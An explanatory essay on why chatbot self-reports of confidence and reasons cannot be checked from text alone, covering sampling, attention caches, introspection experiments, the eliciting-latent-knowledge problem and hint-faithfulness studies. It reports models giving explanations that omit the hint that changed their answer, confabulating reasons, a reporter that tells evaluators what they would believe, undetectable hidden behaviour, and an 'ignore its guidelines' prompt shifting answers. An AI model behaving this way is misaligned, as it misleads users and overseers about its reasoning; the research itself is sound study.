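# Why users cannot see what produces a language model's honest-seeming answers

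## How a chatbot's reply is produced and what the reader sees of it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its replies often include self-reports, which are statements about the model itself, such as how sure it is, why it gave an answer or what it does not know. Many self-reports are honest-seeming output, meaning text that reads as sincere and candid, whatever produced it. The mechanism behind such a statement is the computation inside the network that causes it. That computation may be closely related to what the statement describes or unrelated to it.

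In an invented exchange, a user asks a chatbot whether Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles, and it replies "Yes." The user asks "Are you sure?" and gets "Yes, I'm fairly sure." Then the user asks "Why did you say that?" and gets "I compared the longitudes of the two cities. Reno is near 120 degrees west and Los Angeles is near 118." Anyone can confirm the geography with an atlas, but not the chatbot's reports about its confidence and its reasons.

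### One token at a time

Software first cuts the conversation into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. Common words are usually one token each, and rare words are split into several. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", in which one widespread scheme splits only "Leiden", into "Lei" and "den". Besides the conversation, the input contains markers that show whose turn it is and, usually, instructions from the company that the user does not see.

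The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. The smallest GPT-2, from 2019, had 12 layers. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a mid-sized model that researchers can download and examine, has 64. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a further step then reworks each list separately. The numbers at all these stages are called the model's activations. By the later layers, the list for the question mark at the end of the question about Reno also contains information the model has assembled to predict what comes next.

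After the last layer the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above. The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. A sampling routine draws one token from it at random, in proportion to the probabilities. (A temperature of 0 means in practice that the routine takes the likeliest token.) The program appends that token to the text, and the model runs again on a text that is now one token longer, until the draw produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*,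 write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model together with the random draw, and $\oplus$ joins the new token to the end. "Yes, I'm fairly sure." takes about seven rounds of this.

### What the draw throws away

Suppose that, at the start of the first reply, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.52 and "No" 0.48, with almost nothing left for other tokens. The two scores then differ by only 0.08. On another question, "Yes" might have a probability of 0.99 and "No" 0.01, a difference in score of about 4.6. If the model samples "Yes" both times, the user sees the same word in both replies. In the close case, the model would have opened with "No" in nearly half of all runs, and that "No" would have looked just as definite.

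A single "Yes" carries a little information. A reader who thought the two cases equally likely beforehand should put the 0.99 case at about 66% after seeing it (0.99 divided by the sum of 0.99 and 0.52). Asking again in new conversations would provide more information, since ten runs would give about five "Yes" answers in the 0.52 case and most likely ten in the 0.99 case. But a low temperature makes this test less informative, because the 0.52 rises to 0.69 at $T = 0.1$, and at $T = 0$ both cases produce "Yes" every time.

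Real figures look much like the invented ones. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. Once the model had replied that it had one, they asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, asking each question in 200 separate runs. At temperature 1, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 answered "Yes" to 7 in 60.5% of runs and to 6 in 20%. At temperature 0.1, the share for 7 rose to 89.5%. A user sees only one run, in which the answer reads like a report on a number already chosen.

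The missing probability shouldn't be treated as the model's true confidence, because it also depends on wording. "Yes" loses probability when "Correct" or "It does" would serve equally well, though the choice between them has no bearing on geography. Measurement is needed to establish how closely such probabilities follow actual correctness. Users mostly cannot do this because most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*.

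### What happens when the user asks why

When the user asks "Are you sure?", the model repeats the same procedure on the whole conversation, which now includes its own "Yes". It computes a distribution over possible next tokens, draws one, and continues token by token. The same thing happens when the user asks "Why did you say that?", and no separate routine looks up what caused the earlier answer.

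The LessWrong essay *AI chatbots don't know why they did it* is wrong to say that a chatbot "forgets its thought process immediately", because later computation in these networks can still reach some of the earlier computation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) makes a different claim, that the "explanations" people get by prompting are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process behind the prediction. This claim is about what models write, so experiments can test it.

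The reason lies in the attention step. In every layer, each token position $i$ gets three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the intuition: the query stands for the information a position needs, the key for what it has to offer, and the value for the content it contributes. The output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of values,

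$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The sum covers every earlier position and no later one. So later tokens cannot alter the activations of earlier ones, a property that *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) sets out formally. When the model produces its answer to "Why did you say that?", its attention layers can draw on keys and values from the very position where "Yes" came out. Servers usually keep these vectors in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. If a server has deleted them, it computes the same ones again from the text. The list of probabilities itself is not among them, because the model computes it above the last attention step, but much of what went into it is.

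Levy and colleagues, however, stress that the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens, so the tokens are the only thing that persists from one round to the next. They compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word each time. The comparison is fair as an account of what information persists, but it understates the model's access to its earlier work. The person has to think everything through again from the words alone, whereas a transformer has the intermediate results for every earlier word available in every round. A user cannot recompute the activations, because they are determined by the text and the weights (the numbers that training has fixed in the network) together, and the user has only the text.

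*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) starts from the same fact about the cache but goes too far in concluding that a decision the model never writes down "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware". If the text so far pushes the network towards seven, that push is present in the activations, and later tokens can attend to it. The outcome of a random choice leaves no trace if it never became a token, because randomness enters the process only through the sampled token.

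Three experiments show that models sometimes use the internal information available to them. Kumaran and colleagues studied stated confidence, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found that information about confidence gathers at the first position after the answer, before any request for a rating. When they replaced the activations there with those from a question on which the model had stated low confidence, the rating for the original question went down, although its text had not changed. The ratings also reflected more than token probabilities. This is good evidence that a statement like "I'm fairly sure" can draw on internal information. However, the setting was narrower than a chat, because the model gave short answers and was formally asked to pick a confidence class. In a chat, the model may also take a user's "Are you sure?" as a hint that the answer was wrong.

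Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to the question "Why did you say that?". Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude models normally said the word was an accident. A model could conclude this by working out from the text what it would have said, or by consulting its earlier activations. To distinguish these, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" at positions before the inserted word and left the text unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often and sometimes said it was intentional. Adding the pattern after the word had no such effect. The earlier activations therefore influenced the answer. In the same replies, the model also made up a story about why it had thought of bread.

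A model can also carry information about its earlier processing that its answer doesn't reflect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added the pattern for a concept to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked in the next turn whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when they had injected nothing, even though intermediate layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the last few layers. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without one. The signal was available with or without the document, but nothing in the generation process requires an answer to use it.

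The model cannot use text that is no longer in its context, the stretch of conversation it receives as input. Long conversations can exceed the context's limit, and some systems discard the model's hidden reasoning after each turn. If the chatbot had compared longitudes in hidden reasoning that the system then discarded, it could not use that comparison to answer "Why did you say that?" If the server then processes the shortened conversation from the beginning, even the activations at the word "Yes" differ from those that first produced it.

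### A number that nobody picked

A guessing game can test whether a chatbot's report of its own past action is true. In Bulls-and-Cows, one player secretly picks a five-digit number without repeated digits and scores the other player's guesses. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. In every game, ChatGPT's first reply stated that it had picked a number, and its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the testers guessed 73685, ChatGPT answered that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT replied in one game that it had forgotten. In each of the other four, it named a number that contradicted at least four of its answers.

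Five games on one account are a small sample, and a player that had fixed a number but made scoring mistakes would also contradict itself. The test by Huang and colleagues involves no scoring. If a model fixes a number from 1 to 10 and answers truthfully, its shares of "Yes" across the ten questions, one for each number, must add up to 1. Of the 17 models they tried, all from 2024 and 2025, seven answered "No" to every number, giving a sum of 0. The GPT-4o version above came close to 1, with a sum of 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3. For most of these models, "I've thought of a number" suited the conversation but did not refer to a number they had fixed.

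The same process can produce a candid admission. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which a user playing Hangman with Gemini 3 asks about the secret word. According to the reply, the word is not written anywhere in the conversation and the model has no hidden memory to keep it in. The reply then offers to continue with a word that the model will now "mentally" lock in. The admission fits how the system works, but the offer, made a few lines later in an equally frank tone, contradicts it.

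### Where the candid tone comes from

Models write like this because of how developers train them. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in text that can run to trillions of tokens. People wrote most of that text, and they constantly use phrases like "I think", "I'm fairly sure" and "I said that because", so the model becomes likely to produce them too. Lindsey points out that the text also includes many people's descriptions of their own minds, which give a model a "playbook" for acting introspective whether or not it is. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample dialogues, which set a persona and a tone, and then on preferences. In a common method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, people compare replies, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that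 the second network scores highly. Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty" among its rules.

This training can make hedges informative. If graders check answers and penalize confident mistakes, a model scores higher when it hedges on the questions it tends to get wrong. But graders, whether people or programs, ordinarily see only the text. They can tell whether "I'm fairly sure" suits the answer, but not whether anything in the model's activations corresponds to it, so two replies with the same wording receive the same reward.

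### What a self-report can get right

A statement is true if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the model internally represents as true. Suppose a user asks whether Reno is further west than Los Angeles, and the model answers "Yes" because the user's wording suggested that answer, even though it internally represents Los Angeles as further west. The answer is true, since Reno is further west, but it isn't honest. If the model had answered "No", the answer would have been honest but wrong.

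An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects the factors that produced the answer. The sentence about longitudes is plausible, and the longitudes in it are correct. But Reno and Los Angeles are a common geography quiz question, and the network may have produced "Yes" by reproducing the quiz answer without comparing the longitudes. In that case the explanation is unfaithful, and a reader cannot discover this by checking a map.

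A self-report is accurate if its content is correct, for whatever reason, and grounded if the state or process it describes caused it. Lindsey's example is a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is accurate, but the model writes it because training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture. If a report is grounded, changing the state it describes should change the report. "I'm fairly sure" would fail this test if the model wrote it after every answer, even if the model was usually right.

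A model introspects when it produces an accurate, grounded report of its own state through internal access, not by rereading its own text. "I'm fairly sure" would count if it correctly described a confidence signal that formed along with the answer and shaped the wording. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, emphasize the causal connection between the state and the report. Lindsey also requires the model to represent internally that it is in the state before it writes the report. Suppose experimenters stimulate a network until "love" is its most likely next word, and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The report is accurate and grounded, but it is not introspection by Lindsey's definition.

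Confabulation is a sincere-sounding account of one's own states or reasons that is made up to fit, rather than based on those states or reasons. The story about why bread had come to mind is one example. The sentence about longitudes would be another if the model had merely recalled a quiz answer. Confabulation involves no intent to deceive, and its wording can be identical to that of a grounded report.

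### What reaches the reader

After asking the three questions about Reno, the user sees three short replies. The table lists them alongside the rest of what went into the exchange.

| Part of the process | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| The tokens drawn for the answer text | All of them |
| The tokens that might have come instead, and all the probabilities | Usually nothing; new runs of the same question give a rough idea |
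| The activations | Nothing; recomputing them takes the weights and the full input |
| Whether "I'm fairly sure" or the stated reason drew on earlier activations | Nothing direct; finding out takes experiments inside the network |
| The company's instructions and the model's hidden reasoning | Nothing, a summary or the full text, depending on the product |
| Earlier messages that have left the context | Often still on the screen, although the model no longer receives them |

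## Theory: why the same text can come from different mechanisms

A user who reads "Yes, I'm fairly sure" may want to know whether a state of confidence inside the model produced those words. The words alone probably can't settle this, because several mechanisms could produce the same text in reply to the user's questions. The text fits all of them, so choosing between them takes other evidence. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The statement may still be grounded in a state of confidence, but a closer reading is unlikely to reveal whether it is.

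### What the reader has besides the text

The first premise is roughly true within a single conversation. Outside it, a reader can check claims against the facts, regenerate a reply or find out how the company trained the model. People don't always use these options. Sarkar recounts how New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyer could have searched those databases, but no database exists for checking a model's statement about its own reasons, such as "I chose this because...".

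Self-reports sometimes include a claim that a reader can check. In an example from *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps. In the last step, Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The earlier steps, such as brainstorming and picturing the savanna, sound just as sincere but are much harder to check. Comsa and Shanahan conclude that the whole account most likely imitates how human writers describe their work, though they allow that "thinking about" elephants might loosely correspond to activations that represent elephants.

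### Several routes to one sentence

The second premise needs mechanisms that could exist in a chatbot. "I'm fairly sure" might be a grounded report, since Kumaran and colleagues found in experiments that confidence information inside a model can shape its stated confidence. Or the model might be imitating people, who often write this phrase after similar answers.

A third possibility is that the model learned the phrase because raters, who see only the text, liked it. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) considers a model that sometimes falsely denies having some inner state. Training would not detect the error, and the model would keep denying it at the same rate.

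Finally, the model may be playing a character who talks this way. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) consider a developer who wants a model to keep its hidden instructions secret and could train it to answer "I can't say" or "I don't know" when a user asks for them. They advise against "I don't know" because it is untruthful. A user who gets that answer cannot tell whether the model has no hidden instructions or is withholding them.

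These mechanisms can overlap. A model may play a candid assistant best by using an internal confidence signal, in which case its statement is both part of a role and grounded in that signal. A reader deciding how much weight to give "I'm fairly sure" needs to know whether the words depend on the state they describe.

### How much a sentence should change a reader's mind

Bayes' theorem puts numbers on this. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a self-report is grounded, and $t$ the text the reader sees:

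$$P(G \mid t) = \frac{P(t \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(t \mid G)\,P(G) + P(t \mid \neg G)\,P(\neg G)}$$

Suppose the reader begins with a probability of 0.7 that the report is grounded. If grounded and ungrounded reporters are equally likely to write "I'm fairly sure" here, the probability stays at 0.7. If grounded reporters write it with probability 0.9 and ungrounded ones with probability 0.8, it rises to (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.72. Raising it to 0.95 would take a sentence that grounded reporters are about eight times as likely to write as ungrounded ones. Few sincere-sounding phrases have a ratio close to that, since ungrounded reporters learned from the same human writing.

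A claim that the user can check can provide better evidence. Suppose the user asks how often the chatbot would answer "Yes" to the Reno question in ten new conversations. It replies "About half the time", and the user runs the ten conversations. The table uses invented likelihoods, and every row starts from a prior probability of 0.7.

| What the reader observes | Likelihood if grounded | Likelihood if not | Probability of "grounded" afterwards |
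|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase that both kinds of reporter use equally | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| A phrase slightly more common in grounded reports | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| A forecast that turns out right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| A forecast that turns out wrong | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.23 |

The correct forecast is strong evidence that the reporter is grounded because an ungrounded reporter would seldom get it right. The statement "I am a language model" is easy to verify, but it is very weak evidence because ungrounded reporters write it too.

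A model may predict its own answers impressively well without monitoring the process that produced earlier ones. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), it may silently work out the answer and report the result, or it may retrieve a fact about itself stored during training. Researchers have designed tests of privileged access to rule out such explanations, and van Duijn and colleagues describe the results as mixed.

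### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

Training may not remove the ungrounded reporters, even though developers can penalize wrong answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. To forecast well, it has to represent what is happening in the room, including any thief who tampers with the camera. The developers then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal states. They can train it only on scenes simple enough for a person to be confident of the answer.

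Two different reporters would get perfect scores on those scenes. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator searches the points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's pack. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. In the training scenes people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers. But if a thief has stolen the diamond and fooled the camera, the translator answers "No" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the simulator answers "Yes".

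Training on these scores therefore does not favor the translator. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, the simulator scores higher, because it copies the mistakes while the translator loses points for correct answers. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues developed the problem, later invited proposals for solving it. One idea in the center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the predictor's state. The center's counterexample is a simulator that uses that state as a source of random numbers. It picks at random among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers vary with the state without describing it.

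Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into a theorem. They call an answer $y$ to a question about some variable $Y$ honest if the system considers no other value more probable:

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

Here $P_A$ is the system's own beliefs and $o$ is what it observes. Suppose the evaluators make no errors during training but would make one in some situation outside it. Friedl and colleagues proved that a training method with no preference among systems that perform equally well in training may then produce one that simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators do make errors during training, in a pattern the system can learn, every system that scores optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluators.

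The first result shows that a failure is possible but gives no estimate of how likely it is, which someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot also needs to know. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, such as those that are easy to learn, and Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer. But they study worst cases, in which one possible failure is enough to reject a method.

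It also covers only methods that judge behavior. Researchers who can inspect the network have more evidence. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied models that had learned a preference through training and then reported on it. The computations behind the decision and the report resembled each other more in models with faithful reports than in models with unfaithful ones. Chat users cannot make this comparison because they see only inputs and outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's maker can hide behavior in it that no practical amount of input-output testing will find.

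Christiano and colleagues wrote about facts in the world, such as where a diamond is. Self-reports are harder in one respect, because people can check so few of them. Developers can compare "I'm fairly sure" with the share of answers that turn out right. But they can usually judge "I compared the longitudes" only by their own sense of how someone would answer a geography question, and a human simulator would give that same explanation. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) proposes training models on questions about themselves with known answers, such as what capabilities they have, and then examining whether their other self-reports become more reliable. This could make reports more likely to be grounded, but it relies on the training carrying over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, where the two reporters give different answers.

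### Playing a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain the text differently in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Pretraining exposes a model to many characters in novels, interviews and forum posts, and a chatbot's instructions describe one more, a helpful assistant. The model continues the dialogue as that character plausibly would. They prefer to compare this to improvised theater, because the model does not settle on one character in advance. At each point many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

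They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has supposedly thought of an object answers each question consistently with its earlier answers. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the answers. This could not happen if it had fixed the object at the start and reported it truthfully. The number games of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, support this for many models.

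The paper offers ways to learn something from self-reports, though many people take role play as a reason to give up on them. If a chatbot is making up an answer, the meaning will vary widely when the user regenerates the reply. A chatbot whose training data contained a falsehood will repeat it consistently, much as a sincere but mistaken person would. A chatbot playing a deceiver may also be consistent within one conversation but contradict itself across several. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer, who lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A user who plays both buyers in separate conversations will catch the contradiction.

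These tests identify patterns in what a chatbot says, but they don't show whether a report is grounded. If a chatbot always explains its answer about Reno by saying it compared longitudes, it passes the regeneration test, but it may repeat that explanation only because it is the most natural one.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before post-training and considered the effect of further training unclear. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to finished assistants. They argue that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the model learned in pretraining. They give two examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar with phrases like "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Developers would have no reason to reward such statements, so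 human characters learned in pretraining are a good explanation for them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the idea explains.

What an assistant says about its emotions can depend heavily on its developer's choices. Marks and colleagues note that a company could train its assistant to deny having emotions, to express whichever emotions users like best, or to give a fixed statement that the matter is unclear. The company could also try not to influence emotional language, but they do not think the result would be authentic. The assistant would probably repeat expressions that were common in pretraining, especially those of earlier chatbots.

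### Explanations and working memory

Sarkar argues that a model's explanation of its answer cannot reflect how it produced that answer if it has no access to that information. Explanations in the technical sense draw on facts about the mechanism, such as the training data, weights or activations behind an output. Sarkar calls a chatbot's account of its own answer an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe, and argues that this is true even when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation.

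The impossibility claim holds only if models have no access to their earlier computation. Today's chatbots have some, as the previous section showed, so the claim fails for them. Still, a model need not use that access when it explains itself, and a reader cannot see whether it did. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, state as fact that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, which is too strong for the same reason. They make a better case against the assumption, common in tests of explanations, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

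Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations, because arguments for and against an answer can help a user judge it, whatever produced them. A chatbot could say that it cannot explain its own behavior and then offer such arguments, labeled as arguments. That would have served the lawyer who asked whether the cases were real better than a second assurance. But the proposed disclaimer would overstate what is known, because it rules out all grounded explanations.

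The text that a reasoning model writes before its answer might seem to escape this problem, because the model produces it first and then uses it. Levy and colleagues argue that it is working memory and should not be read as an explanation. They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number follows from all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

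A program that extends a list one number at a time needs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to get to 42. But the list doesn't show how the program works, because another program could print the same list by using the formula $C_n = \binom{2n}{n}/(n+1)$ or by looking the numbers up. A program that works out two numbers per step and prints only the second would leave just 1, 5, 42. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. Its notes would read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would mislead anyone who read them literally, but its final answer would still be correct.

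The example shows that working notes can be incomplete, or can mean something different to the system that wrote them, but not that this is usually true of a language model's notes. Levy and colleagues mention a reason to expect otherwise: training on vast amounts of ordinary language may incline a model to use words in their ordinary sense, and a private code would take extra work. Text that serves as memory can also explain an answer. If a model writes down two longitudes and its next step uses those numbers to reach "Yes", the text contains part of the real cause. Experiments are needed to tell whether this happens in a given case, and Levy and colleagues are too sweeping when they list it as settled that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation.

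### What more questions can achieve

The second premise covers only "the questions the reader asks", and a reader can ask many more. In the Bayesian calculation, one answer with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8 barely changed the probability. Ten independent answers of that kind would raise it from 0.7 to about 0.88, and twenty to about 0.96. Pure imitation also becomes harder to sustain as the questions become more varied and more of the answers can be checked. At some point, the simplest way for a model to report its states correctly may be to use those states.

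Answers are rarely independent, however. If a habit from training produces "I'm fairly sure" after every reply, the twentieth occurrence is no more evidence than the first. Varying the questions can expose such a habit. Šekrst asked a small post-trained model from the OLMo 2 family questions about consciousness, running each one 25 times. When asked "Are you conscious?", the model denied being conscious 23 times. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it denied being conscious 15 times and affirmed it 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it affirmed it 19 times. A user who saw only the first version would have read calm, consistent denials.

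The experiment shows that the wording of the prompt, rather than any stable view of itself, largely determined what this model wrote. No one can check which answer was right, and people also adapt their answers to how a question is asked. The model has about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots, so the figures don't apply to them.

Knowledge of training also helps readers, because it changes the probability they start from. Šekrst found that "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining collection of some 383 billion tokens, but occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues for OLMo 2. After the developers trained the model on these dialogues, the probability that it would continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings" rose from 0.0013 to 0.25. A reader who learns this has good reason to treat the denial as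 a learned formula. If the reader's starting probability drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the same likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8 raise it only to about 0.33.

The same reasoning applies to claims of consciousness, so neither the denials nor the affirmations are good evidence. Šekrst also concedes that an internal state could still contribute to a sentence that has been traced to its source in the data. And knowing how a chatbot was trained can give readers a reason to trust it, for instance if graders penalized confident mistakes. Outsiders mostly lack such details because the companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their training data.

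### People misreport their reasons too

One objection is that people would fail the same standard. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it. In other experiments, outsiders who read only a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons that the participants gave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior with common ideas about what influences people, which an observer could apply just as well.

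In studies of choice blindness, people defend choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some cited details that only this face had, such as earrings. Claude's made-up story about bread in Lindsey's experiment closely resembles these explanations.

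So a chatbot's "I chose this because..." may be no worse than many human explanations. But Nisbett and Wilson thought that people, though often wrong about the causes of their behavior, have real access to things like their current sensations, plans and focus of attention. When people trust testimony in everyday life, they rely heavily on reports of things like these, and they have more to go on than the speaker's sincere tone.

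One reason to believe a person's report of pain is that people are similar. Someone who has had toothache knows that pain leads to complaints about pain, and can assume that other people work in much the same way. This assumption doesn't carry over to a neural network that learned to write such complaints by predicting text. Another reason is independent evidence that the report depends on the state it describes. Šekrst notes that people also learn from others how to talk about feelings, and that their reports are credible because of evidence of this dependence. Without it, a report is like a recording of someone saying that it is raining, which carries no information about today's weather. For language models, such evidence exists for stated confidence in some settings, but it comes from laboratories and users can't see it in a chat.

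Of the ways people judge whether to believe each other, checking a track record carries over best to chatbots. Someone who notes a chatbot's stated confidence on a few hundred questions and looks up the answers will learn how often it is right when it says "I'm fairly sure." The record applies only to that version of the model and that kind of question, and a company can replace the model overnight. Users usually can't keep such a record for the reasons a chatbot gives for its answers, because they never find out the real reasons.

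## Experiments that change the cause of an answer and check the stated reasons

Stated reasons are hard to check mainly because nobody knows the real ones, so researchers supply a cause themselves. They add something to a question, confirm that the model's answer changes, and then check whether the model's explanation mentions the addition. This requires no access to the model's internals.

### One question, asked twice

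Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the lungs is A, and a model picks A. The experimenters ask again in a new conversation, with an added sentence stating that the answer key gives C. If the model now picks C, the sentence very probably made the difference, and a complete explanation would mention it. Over many questions, the experimenters keep only the answers that moved to the hinted option and compute

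$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the hint and whose text mentions it}}{\text{answers that moved to the hint}}$$

If 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 50 of the texts that accompany them mention the hint, the rate is 25%. The text can be the reasoning trace, which a reasoning model writes before its answer, or the answer text that the user reads. A few answers switch by chance. With three wrong options, a chance switch from the right answer to a wrong one lands on the hinted option about a third of the time.

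A user whose question contains the hint sees only that run. They read "C" and perhaps a reason for it, but don't see that the same model answers A without the hint. Users can imitate the experiment by removing a cause they suspect. For example, someone who wrote "I think it's C" can ask again in a new conversation without that remark. They can't do this for causes they haven't thought of or can't remove, such as the company's hidden instructions.

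### How often models mention the hint

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They biased prompts in ways such as placing the answers to example questions in a pattern or attributing an answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the bias. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is not an obvious explanation.

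*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. For example, one hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, and another said that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation. Hints changed 10,276 answers. A Claude model, used as an automated judge, classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

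These figures depend heavily on how the researcher detects an acknowledgement. Young's second procedure first searched for telltale phrases, then passed only the remaining traces to a panel of three other models. It gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 82.6%, and the two procedures disagreed most about the professor.

| Hint | Claude judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
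| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

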